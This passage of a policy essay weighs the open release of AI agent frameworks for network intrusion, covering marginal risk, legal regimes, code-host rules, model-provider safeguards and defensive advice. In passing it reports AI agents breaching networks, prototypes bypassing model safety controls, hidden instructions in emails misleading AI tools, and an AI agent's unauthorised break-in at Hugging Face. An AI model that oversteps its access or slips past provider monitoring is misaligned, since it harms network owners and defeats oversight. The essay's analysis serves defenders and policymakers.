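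Uptake by the companies that run critical infrastructure has been slow. Theori, which came third in the contest, had agreements with fewer than five of them. Some companies thought their own staff were enough, and others were interested but couldn't get permission. Many of these companies will still benefit, because their suppliers use the open-source software that the teams repaired.

The contest rewarded repairs, which are of little use to an intruder. A list of unrepaired flaws is useful to both defenders and attackers, and Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, warned Cybersecurity Dive that attackers could benefit. The contest systems search source code for flaws, whereas ARTEX breaks into other people's networks. Their release is therefore good evidence for publishing tools that find and fix flaws, but much weaker evidence for publishing a complete intrusion framework.

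### The case for restraint

Supporters of restraint reply that equal tools do not give both sides equal chances. An attacker needs only one weakness, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, explain, while the defender has to deal with all of them. Suppose a network has 50 weaknesses and its owner has a 98% chance of repairing each one in time. The chance that at least one remains is

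$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64.$$

Defenders respond by building several layers of protection, so that one weakness does not expose everything. If an intruder had to get through three layers, each with an independent 64% chance of a gap, the chance of a gap in all three would be about 26%. Real layers are rarely independent, since a stolen administrator's password may open all three. An agent can also keep trying at little expense until something works or somebody notices.

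Fixing vulnerabilities takes people as well as tools. Happe and colleagues describe the case of cURL, a networking program that runs on billions of devices. The share of its security reports that were valid fell from about 15% to 5% in 2025 as people submitted AI-written reports, and in early 2026 the project stopped paying rewards. An expert may need hours to reject a plausible false report that a model can write in seconds. The reports have since improved, which helps security, but the small team of maintainers now has more work and spends several hours a day on good reports.

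Publication also can't be undone, as Kapoor and colleagues point out for open-weight models and ARTEX confirmed for code. When the risk is uncertain, this favours waiting, since a developer can still publish later. But waiting leaves some organisations with vulnerabilities that a free test would have revealed.

Critics also argue that a framework can help attackers even if all its parts were already public, because putting the parts together takes time and some skill, and a published framework lets one person do that work for everyone. The operator of BOSSAI, for example, carried reports between agents by hand despite having free access to software for passing work between them. According to Litvak's (2020) summary of the critics' view in *VB2020*, free tools spare attackers development costs.

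### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues tried to make such disputes more precise by assessing marginal risk against a stated baseline, such as closed models or existing technology. Their assessment has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Establish how much risk exists without the release.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that the release adds to the risk.
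5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied their framework for assessing marginal risk to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for the purpose, no one was known to have succeeded with an open model, and defenders could use the same models. They assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools.

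The February 2024 verdict can't simply be carried over to 2026, because attackers have since used open-weight models in real operations, BOSSAI among them. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations of open-weight models still do not compare them systematically with existing tools and closed models.

The risk added by releasing a framework depends on what attackers could do without it. In a hypothetical group of 100 would-be attackers, 30 can carry out a certain attack without any new tool, and 40 can do so with a newly published framework. The framework therefore adds 10 attackers. If 8 of those 10 could have used a commercial agent instead, it adds only 2.

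The number of attackers a framework adds depends on what else is available to them, which can change after publication. If the commercial provider became better at spotting abuse and shut out 6 of the 8 attackers who could use it, the same framework would add 8 attackers instead of 2.

Developers can also mislead themselves by considering one release at a time. Suppose there is no commercial alternative, but five interchangeable frameworks would each enable the same 10 people to carry out attacks. Withdrawing any one framework would change nothing, because the other four would remain. Each developer could correctly say that their own framework adds no attackers, yet together the five add 10. The ARTEMIS paper defends its release partly on the grounds that similar tools are available. This argument may be sound for a single release, but it can't show that releasing such tools is harmless overall.

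Counting attackers also leaves out how the framework affects the 30 who could already attack without it. Suppose each of them breaches one organisation a month with no agent, two with a commercial agent and three with the framework, while each newcomer breaches one.

| Hypothetical situation | People able to attack | Breaches per month |
|---|---|---|
| No agent | 30 | 30 |
| Commercial agent only | 38 | 30 × 2 + 8 × 1 = 68 |
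| Framework published | 40 | 30 × 3 + 10 × 1 = 100 |

Compared with having no agent, the framework adds 70 breaches, 60 of them by people who could already attack. Compared with a commercial agent, it adds two attackers and 32 breaches, 30 of them by experienced attackers. A study that counted only newcomers would therefore miss most of the added breaches.

Greig reports that Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, said ARTEX lets smaller groups run several intrusion campaigns at once, on a scale they could not manage before. Nobody has measured how much of that they could have done with Claude Code or a private tool.

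Even a reliable estimate of the risks would not be enough to decide whether to publish. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not weigh the benefits of release against the risks or cover unforeseen dangers.

### When the release is a scaffold

Kapoor and colleagues were writing about model weights, and a scaffold differs in ways that push the risk in both directions.

A scaffold is much easier to replace than model weights. Training the Llama 2 models took 3.3 million hours of computing on specialised chips, which Kapoor and colleagues price at around $6 million. The LangChain agent that Fang and colleagues built in 2024 took 91 lines of code. Withholding weights can therefore keep a capability from people who could never have trained the model, but a programmer could write a replacement for a simple scaffold in perhaps an afternoon. Large offensive frameworks, which have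 many tools already connected, would take longer to reproduce.

Model providers can also block misuse after a scaffold becomes public. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025), an audit of research prototypes for automated attacks, describes providers as an important defence because anyone can remove the safeguards from published code. At least 21 of the prototypes, or 39%, had public source code. But this defence has limits, since 17% of the prototypes reportedly bypassed a model's safety controls and another 6% used models with weaker controls.

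Open-weight models can be downloaded and run without a provider's supervision. The thesis *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024) found them already comparable to the leading closed models at operating an attack framework in a simulated network. Publishing a scaffold is therefore more dangerous once capable models can be downloaded than when they are available only under supervision.

The third difference is that a scaffold can improve as soon as its user connects a better model, while weights stay the same unless someone trains them further. Happe and colleagues cite cochise, a research prototype whose reported success rate rose by a factor of 16 to 25 with the models that appeared from late 2025. The developers of a published tool cannot control these upgrades, and a risk assessment made at release soon goes out of date.

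Happe and colleagues imagine a developer who builds the best available safeguards into a penetration-testing agent to keep it from attacking the wrong systems. A user later connects a new model that bypasses these safeguards in a way nobody could have foreseen. They argue that the developer still contributed to the outcome but deserves less blame. That seems fair for the particular failure. But being unable to foresee it is a weaker excuse for the general risk, because anyone who publishes an agent in 2026 knows that stronger models are coming, even if they can't predict what those models will do.

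### Metasploit, Cobalt Strike and the older dispute

The security industry has faced a similar situation with Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, two testing tools that attackers have also used for years. Metasploit is a free penetration-testing framework that packages attacks on known flaws. Cobalt Strike, which dates from 2012, is a commercial product that imitates an intruder so that companies can test their defences.

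Virus Bulletin's *VB2020 presentation & paper* (2020) describes a dispute over publishing such tools. Supporters say the tools educate newcomers and help defenders test their own protection, while opponents call publishing them irresponsible. Paul Litvak of Intezer complained that there was very little evidence for either view and set out to collect some.

Litvak checked 80 open-source projects for code that reappeared in thousands of malware samples already linked to particular groups. Another 29 tools came from published reports. The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* reports that attackers at every level used the tools, from people who copied code without understanding it to government agencies. Turla, one of the more sophisticated groups, had used Metasploit for two years to gain initial access, partly because a tool anyone can download reveals little about who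 is using it.

Litvak found that attackers used remote-control tools and other complete frameworks more than most other kinds of published tools, which supports the argument about packaging. Litvak explained that these frameworks contain everything needed for the next intrusion, and therefore doubted that publishing them was beneficial, but said there was no hard data on the benefits. Intezer's work supports openness, because it used shared code, which is difficult to disguise, to recognise malware and found Lazarus group tools that had gone almost undetected.

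The study measured use rather than marginal risk, so it can't show how many of the groups would otherwise have written or bought their own tools. Litvak explains that criminals use free tools to stretch limited resources, which suggests that at least some would have attacked less without them.

*Malware gangs love open source* (2020) found that attackers rarely adopted tools that took a deeper understanding to use, however powerful the tools were. An agent framework lowers this barrier because the model can interpret the results and choose the next step. The fact that the world coped with the release of Metasploit is therefore only limited reassurance about releasing agent frameworks.

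Happe and colleagues also argue that the range of actions, the possible damage and the number of capable users are harder to predict with an agent than with Metasploit. Metasploit gave more people access to attacks, but it offered a fixed set of them and left the user to choose the target and the steps. The researchers consider the combination new, though each part has precedents.

Cobalt Strike's owner sells the tool instead of giving it away, but this did not keep it from attackers, because criminals pirated it. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) describes how they used cracked older copies to spread ransomware. Microsoft also found groups linked to Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran using such copies.

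It did make a later crackdown easier. In March 2023 a US court allowed Microsoft, Cobalt Strike's owner Fortra and a health-sector security organisation to act against servers used in attacks. Police in several countries joined the effort, and internet companies took 593 of 690 reported addresses offline. After two years, Fortra said the number of unauthorised copies in use had fallen by 80% (The Record, *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*).

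The figure comes from a company with an interest in the result, and some attackers may have moved to other tools. It still suggests that sustained pressure can reduce the use of software that criminals have already copied. Courts and internet companies could take similar action against ARTEX servers. But most open-source licences let anyone copy and run the code, so developers of open frameworks usually have no unauthorised copies to pursue.

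### General-purpose and offensive frameworks

The case for keeping LangChain, AutoGPT and CrewAI open is much stronger than the case for restricting them. Attackers have easy substitutes, and nobody has publicly confirmed an attack built directly on any of the three, so restrictions would burden many lawful developers and provide very little protection.

The case for open release is weaker for ready-made assistants such as Hermes Agent, which attackers have used repeatedly. But Hermes Agent also has many lawful uses and close commercial substitutes, such as Claude Code. The marginal risk probably comes less from the assistant than from the models it can run without supervision.

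Fewer people have a lawful use for offensive frameworks than for other agent frameworks, and offensive frameworks make it easier to break into systems. The quick spread of ARTEX among separate groups suggests that publication helped attackers. Penetration testers also benefit from such tools, but nobody has published a count of the weaknesses that ARTEX helped defenders repair, which makes it hard to weigh the benefits against the breaches.

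On this evidence, it is hard to justify publishing a complete, ready-to-run intrusion framework by arguing that its parts are already public or that it helps defenders in general. The Hacker News reports that the Italian and Swiss cyber agencies have warned about attacks with ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI, Cairn, PentAGI and DeepSeek Harness, so another framework of the same quality would now add little to what attackers can do. A clearly better one could still make many existing attackers faster.

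### Between full release and none

Developers can give a tool only to people they have vetted, instead of releasing it to everyone or withholding it entirely. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) describes such an arrangement for 1,554 test requests that researchers use to measure whether models refuse to write harmful code. The software is due to be public, but researchers have to apply for access to the requests.

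Restricted access can still bring defenders large benefits. Happe and colleagues report that Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview while Anthropic was limiting access to the model, and made 423 security fixes to Firefox in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. The drawback is that somebody has to decide who gets access, and a rural hospital is less likely to qualify than Mozilla. Happe and colleagues also worry about concentrating that power in American and Chinese companies.

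Copies given only to vetted users can still leak. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's restricted release of its first LLaMA model's weights in 2023 as evidence that such limits are hard to enforce. A developer keeps more control by running the tool as an online service without releasing the code, but users then can't inspect the code or use the tool on a network with no internet connection.

Delaying release works best when there is a definite event to wait for, such as a fix. *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of whether agents can find flaws in phone apps, uncovered 23 previously unreported vulnerabilities. The project published the test software, 13 app environments and 495 automated checks, but only five of the vulnerabilities. It will add others as fixes become available, and is withholding the agents' working attacks and logs.

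If an agent looks for any weakness it can find, its developer can't time the release by warning one software maker and waiting for one repair, as Happe and colleagues explain. The developer could give defenders a head start of, say, six months, but the period would be fairly arbitrary, and the agent might become more capable in the meantime as models improved.

Researchers can also publish their findings without releasing the tool. *Trojan Horse* (2026), a study of how malicious code collections can mislead coding agents, releases software for verifying its results but not the system that generates the attacks. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* notes that Fang and colleagues also kept their agents private. This approach informs defenders and gives attackers less to work with. It also makes results harder to check, although researchers could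 let a few independent laboratories examine the code.

Some developers build limits into their tools. *PentestChain* requires a list of permitted targets before a test begins. This can stop a careless tester from attacking the wrong company, but it doesn't stop a criminal, who can add the victim to the list.

Vetted access seems the best of these options for offensive frameworks where an institution can run it. A university or security company could check applicants, supply a hosted version and publish its findings for everyone else. A lone developer probably lacks the staff and legal advice to do this, and may have to choose between publishing the code on GitHub and keeping it private.

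## Laws, platform rules and defences

Publishing an attack framework may also be illegal, depending largely on what the developer intended and knew. The website hosting the code, the company supplying the model and the organisations under attack can each limit misuse at a different stage.

### Laws on making and supplying hacking tools

Many national laws follow the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime. Article 6 requires member countries to criminalise making, selling or distributing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as illegal access, if the person acts without right and intends someone to use it for such an offence. It exempts tools for authorised testing or for protecting a computer system. Countries can opt out of the part about programs, but not of the ban on distributing stolen passwords.

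LangChain, AutoGPT and CrewAI fall outside this definition because their developers made them for general use. ARTEX is harder to classify because breaking into a network is a lawful test if the owner permits it and an offence otherwise. A court couldn't tell from the code alone whether a framework is primarily for lawful testing or for crime. It would have to look for other evidence of intent, such as how the developer advertised the tool or what they told its users.

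Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act goes further than the treaty. It covers anyone who supplies a program intending it to help with a hacking offence or "believing that it is likely" to be used that way. The maximum sentence is two years. The Crown Prosecution Service advises prosecutors to consider whether a tool has wide lawful use, and whether its author gave it to a closed, vetted list of security professionals or posted it openly. Someone in Britain who kept offering copies of ARTEX after the FBI's November warning would probably find it harder to deny believing that criminal use was likely than a developer who published a new testing tool in July.

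Germany's section 202c makes it an offence to prepare for data theft by producing or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit it. Security professionals feared that the 2007 law would outlaw their tools, and some challenged it in the Federal Constitutional Court. In 2009 the court held that the law covers a program only if its developer made or altered it with criminal use in mind and there are outward signs of that intent. Being suitable for crime is not enough. Under that reading, attackers who add criminal features to Cairn face much greater legal risk than Cairn's original authors.

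China has not joined the Budapest Convention, but Article 285 of its criminal law punishes people who provide tools made specifically for breaking into computer systems, or who provide any tool to someone they know is committing such a crime. The article is relevant to the developer of ARTEX and the owner of CyberStrikeAI, who are both Chinese. The developer's statement that ARTEX was for authorised testing is relevant both to what the tool was made for and to what the developer knew about its users.

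In the United States, the main hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which mainly covers gaining access to computers rather than publishing tools. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors must show the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. The Justice Department has moved away from prosecuting good-faith security research. An attacker who sends an agent into someone else's network is not excused because software carried out the intrusion. The framework's developer, who did not access the network, would normally face charges only for knowingly helping.

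Courts have convicted toolmakers when the evidence of intent was strong. In 2018 a US court sentenced Taylor Huddleston to 33 months in prison for aiding computer intrusions with NanoCore, a remote-control program he had sold to people he knew would misuse it. The same year, a British court jailed Goncalo Esteves for two years over services that helped criminals hide malicious software from antivirus programs. Both men had paying customers whose purposes were fairly plain. A developer who gives code away to strangers with a warning against misuse leaves much less evidence of intent, so these laws probably do little to restrain releases like the one that spread ARTEX.

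### European product rules and export controls

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they fall into certain regulated categories. One category is high-risk uses, which include hiring, credit scoring and the safety of critical infrastructure, but not penetration testing. A framework like ARTEX also contains no model, whereas the Act's strictest rules for general-purpose AI apply to developers of the most capable models. These developers must assess and reduce serious risks, including help with cyberattacks, even if they publish the model's weights. The Act could therefore affect the models an attacker can connect to a framework more than the framework itself.

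The Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, regulates the security of hardware and software sold in the EU. It largely exempts open-source code that nobody supplies commercially, and puts lighter duties on foundations that support open-source projects. It aims to make products harder to attack, but doesn't forbid attack tools. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. Most of the other duties, including security updates, start in December 2027. If the law works, agents will find fewer known flaws to exploit, but it is too early to tell whether it does.

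Export rules also have a gap for openly published software. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls on sensitive goods, agreed to restrict exports of systems for creating, delivering or controlling "intrusion software". They later added exceptions for sharing information about vulnerabilities and for responding to attacks. The controls don't apply to software in the public domain, meaning software that anyone may pass on without restriction. A company may therefore need a licence to sell a private attack framework to a foreign agency, but a developer generally doesn't need one to publish the same framework for the whole world. China is not a member, so these rules would not have bound the developer of ARTEX anyway.

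Export licensing would be difficult to extend to public code, because a licence controls a transfer between a known seller and a known buyer, and people who publish code openly don't know who will download it. Governments could require permission before publication, but this would also cover tools that defenders share across borders every day.

### US bills on AI agents

The US bills of 2026 mostly respond to a different problem, the prospect of AI companies losing control of their own systems, which drew lawmakers' attention after the OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face in July. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) reports that House members Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed security standards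 for companies. By September, senators from both parties were negotiating a broader safety bill (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

The bill most relevant to frameworks comes from senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy. It would make operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Its effect on open source depends on who counts as a developer. A definition limited to companies that deploy their own agents would not cover ARTEX. If the definition also included people who write reusable parts, LangChain's maintainers could be liable for an agent that a stranger built. A volunteer project is less able than OpenAI to pay for lawyers or insurance.

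Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's support for new regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, so the bill's prospects are uncertain.

Lawyers disagree about whether existing law covers such accidents. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson he would not consider a charge under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as it stands. Johnson points out that nobody at the AI companies told the agents to hack anyone, so the companies could argue that they never attempted a crime. Elimu Kajunju, an attorney who works on AI governance, argues that ignorance is a good excuse only for the first incident, because after several a company knows what its agents can do. Kajunju's argument could be extended to the developer of a framework that attackers have used repeatedly,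 but knowing that some strangers will misuse a tool is very different from helping a particular intruder.

Neither position matters much for the people who attacked with ARTEX, because they meant to break in, which was already a crime. The difficulty is finding and arresting them, especially when they work for a foreign government.

### GitHub's rules on dual-use code

Code hosts can act faster than courts. GitHub, the site where many of these frameworks were published, allows "dual-use" security code, which can be used for both research and attacks, and assumes that the people who post it mean well. It forbids using the site to directly support unlawful attacks, for example by delivering malicious programs to victims or controlling hacked computers.

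Under its rules, GitHub may restrict dual-use code in rare cases of very widespread abuse, to disrupt a current attack that uses GitHub to distribute the harmful code. It usually does this by requiring people to log in to see the code. GitHub removes code only as a last resort, keeps restrictions temporary where feasible, and lets project owners appeal. It does not intend a restriction to purge every copy of a project from the site.

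In March 2021, GitHub removed code that demonstrated how to exploit flaws in Microsoft's email server software while attackers were already using those flaws. The Hacker News (2021) traces these revised rules to the criticism that followed. Hanley (2021) announced the changes in *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* and credited users' feedback with making GitHub's intentions clearer.

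The exception fits ARTEX poorly. The tool became widely abused, but attackers need GitHub only to download the code, which they then run elsewhere. GitHub's rules therefore seem to allow copies to stay up unless an attack relies on the site. Cox (2026), in *I’m not going to remove the repository*, found several people still distributing ARTEX on GitHub on 23 November, more than six weeks after its author had withdrawn it. The owner of CyberStrikeAI also withdrew its code.

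GitHub acted differently in May 2026, when it removed the account of a researcher known as Nightmare Eclipse. The researcher had been publishing unpatched Windows flaws since April, each with working attack code, according to The Record's *Microsoft calls zero-day releases ‘never justifiable’ as researcher threatens to drop more*. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the code for six flaws then appeared on GitLab, a rival site, and that the new account there was also blocked.

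The difference in treatment may come down to the type of code. Working code for an unpatched flaw can harm users immediately, and they have no update to install. An agent framework isn't tied to one flaw. Microsoft's *A shared responsibility* (2026) argues that the releases put customers at unnecessary risk because the researcher had not given the company a chance to fix the flaws. But Microsoft owns GitHub, and the code attacked Microsoft's products. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's GitHub bans security researcher who posted zero-day Windows exploits* reported that the grounds for the ban were unspecified at the time, so it is hard to say whether GitHub was applying its dual-use policy.

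GitHub recommends that owners of potentially harmful projects describe the danger in a disclaimer and name a contact for reporting abuse. CyberStrikeAI had a disclaimer, but according to The Hacker News it did little to stop attackers. A disclaimer may help honest users stay within the law and authors defend themselves in court, but criminals can ignore it. Requiring a login would be slightly stronger, because it would deter some casual users and record which accounts viewed the code, with little inconvenience to lawful testers. Attackers could still open accounts under false names.

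### What model providers can stop

A framework without a model is of little use to an attacker, so the companies that run models have more control than code hosts do. They can train a model to refuse harmful requests, monitor for suspicious use and close accounts.

BOSSAI is the best evidence that refusals can hinder an attacker, because refusals pushed its operator towards weaker, less reliable local models. The attacker who breached 14 companies met much less resistance, with at most one policy violation recorded per 100 agent sessions. Many of those sessions may have contained nothing a provider would recognise as an attack, since requests to search files or repair a script look the same in lawful work. Agents make attacks harder to recognise by splitting one intrusion into many ordinary-looking steps.

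An account ban can come too late to stop an intrusion. If the intrusion takes three hours and the provider takes a day to review the suspicious account, the ban can only protect later victims. Attackers using ARTEX can also switch providers, because it works with models from several companies. If they use stolen credentials, closing the account also cuts off the rightful customer.

Strict controls also hinder defenders, as Hugging Face found when it investigated the break-in. Vetted access is meant to solve this by giving approved security teams a model with fewer restrictions. Mozilla's repairs to Firefox show how much an approved user can gain from early access to a strong model. But a login stolen from an approved team would be more useful to an attacker than an ordinary one, so the provider has to monitor vetted accounts too.

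None of these controls applies when someone runs an open-weight model privately. The model's maker never sees the user's requests, there is no account to close, and people can retrain the model to stop refusing. Many attackers instead use online services, whose providers could monitor and ban users even if the model's weights are public.

The AI Security Institute's tests give a rough idea of how much difference controls on the best closed models can make. The institute found open-weight models four to seven months behind, and estimated that the length of security tasks the leading models can reliably complete doubles every 4.7 months. If open models follow the same trend, a lag of $t$ months makes the tasks they can complete shorter by a factor of $2^{t/4.7}$:

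$$2^{4/4.7} \approx 1.8 \quad \text{and} \quad 2^{7/4.7} \approx 2.8.$$

An attacker limited to open-weight models could then reliably complete tasks between just over a third and just over half as long as those the best closed models can handle. This comparison is rough because the two estimates come from different months and different sets of tests. It suggests that a provider's controls keep some capability from attackers at any given time, but mostly delay their access to it rather than prevent it.

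### What CISA and the FBI advise

Only defenders' measures work regardless of which framework or model an attacker uses. In its alert of 30 November, CISA advises organisations to take systems off the internet where they can and install security updates promptly, starting with those for the most dangerous flaws. It also recommends using login methods that a fake website can't capture, giving each account only the access it needs ("least privilege"), and dividing networks so that one break-in doesn't open everything. If an organisation can't update a system quickly, CISA suggests disconnecting the system or protecting it another way.

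CISA also wants organisations to keep their security records on a separate, protected system and watch for sudden bursts of activity. It advises them to decide in advance who may shut down or isolate a system, and to rehearse doing it.

The FBI's notice of 5 December puts more emphasis on how agents combine small errors. A forgotten supplier website might reveal a login that works on a backup server, which holds an administrator's password. A list sorted by severity could rank all three problems low. The FBI therefore recommends first fixing the weaknesses that lie on a path to critical systems. It also suggests automated testing to find these paths, since an occasional penetration test by people shows only how well an organisation would resist attackers working at human speed.

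Programs have accounts too, and their passwords and access keys often stay valid indefinitely. The FBI advises replacing them with credentials that expire quickly and permit only a specific task. Quick expiry would make a key from an old leak useless. It helps less against an agent that uses a stolen key within seconds, so the narrow permissions probably matter more there.

The FBI advises organisations to have a person approve any payment or change to records proposed by an AI tool that reads outside emails or invoices, because attackers can hide instructions in them that mislead the tool.

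### Why old defences still work

CISA says attackers' techniques are unchanged. If so, keeping a system off the internet or up to date should stop an agent just as it would a person. In Unit 42's Hermes Agent case, for example, the targets' settings seem to have been enough to keep the agent out.

Some old measures may even be more useful against agents than against people. Suppose an organisation has 100 possible ways in, each with an independent 1% chance of working. A person with time to try only ten gets in with probability

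$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 10\%,$$

whereas an agent that tries all 100 has a chance of

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

If the organisation closes half of the routes at random, the person still has 50 to choose from and the same 10% chance. The agent's chance falls to $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39%. These numbers are only illustrative, because skilled people don't choose routes at random and one mistake often opens several routes at once. But they show why a forgotten system is more dangerous when attackers are thorough, and why removing one helps more than it used to.

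Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, makes much the same argument. *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026) describes his case for "defensive minimalism", which means exposing to attackers only what people need for their work. Skilled attackers used to concentrate on valuable targets, and everyone else faced mostly crude automated scans. Agents make it practical to examine an obscure company's old websites and custom software, so obscurity no longer protects it.

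Updates can't fix a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that, according to Amazon, attackers who used Cairn against Asian universities allegedly found such a flaw, known as a zero-day. Least privilege and a segmented network can still contain the damage. The Astra models' success on Zero Energy also suggests that good configuration may not be enough without network monitoring.

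No published study compares otherwise similar organisations that did and did not follow the agencies' advice. CISA gives no figures on how its cases began, and Constantin (2026) points out in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that the FBI's notice names no victims. The main support for the advice is how the known attacks worked.

### Where speed strains them

Installing updates is one place where defenders fall behind. Greig and Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*, quote a letter in which senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds warn that testing and installing updates across connected systems can take weeks or months. Vapor Panda went after more than 200 organisations in 11 days from one server. At that rate, it could go after about

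$$\frac{200}{11} \times 30 \approx 550$$

organisations during a 30-day update cycle. Many would not have the flaw in question, but those that did would have less time to fix it than when attackers had to work through a list by hand.

Defenders have even less time to respond to a break-in. Greig reports that Canadian officials, like the FBI, have seen attackers gain privileged access in under three hours. Roth points out that an alert can arrive in seconds, but deciding to take a working system offline still takes an hour. An hour is too long if an agent can get from its first foothold to stealing data in minutes.

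The FBI recommends letting software revoke stolen logins and isolate affected systems automatically, with staff reviewing the action afterwards. False alarms would disrupt legitimate work. If an organisation has 20,000 logins a day and its software wrongly blocks one in every 1,000, it will lock out 20 legitimate users daily. Restoring a login takes minutes, so many organisations could accept that. Wrongly isolating a hospital's patient records or a water company's pumps could do more harm than an intrusion would. CISA advises organisations to approve and test such actions beforehand, which helps them decide which ones are safe to automate.

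Smaller organisations may not have anyone to make that decision. In *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos describes someone at a small water utility who gets an alert at 2 a.m. and has to work out what to disconnect without cutting off the water. Thomas and Louis Eichenbaum of ColorTokens, another security company, both want the US government to help pay for round-the-clock monitoring that small operators can share. Their companies could benefit from such spending, but help is in short supply. Incident response firms told Reuters they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier, according to Greig, and a rural hospital has to compete with much larger victims for their time.
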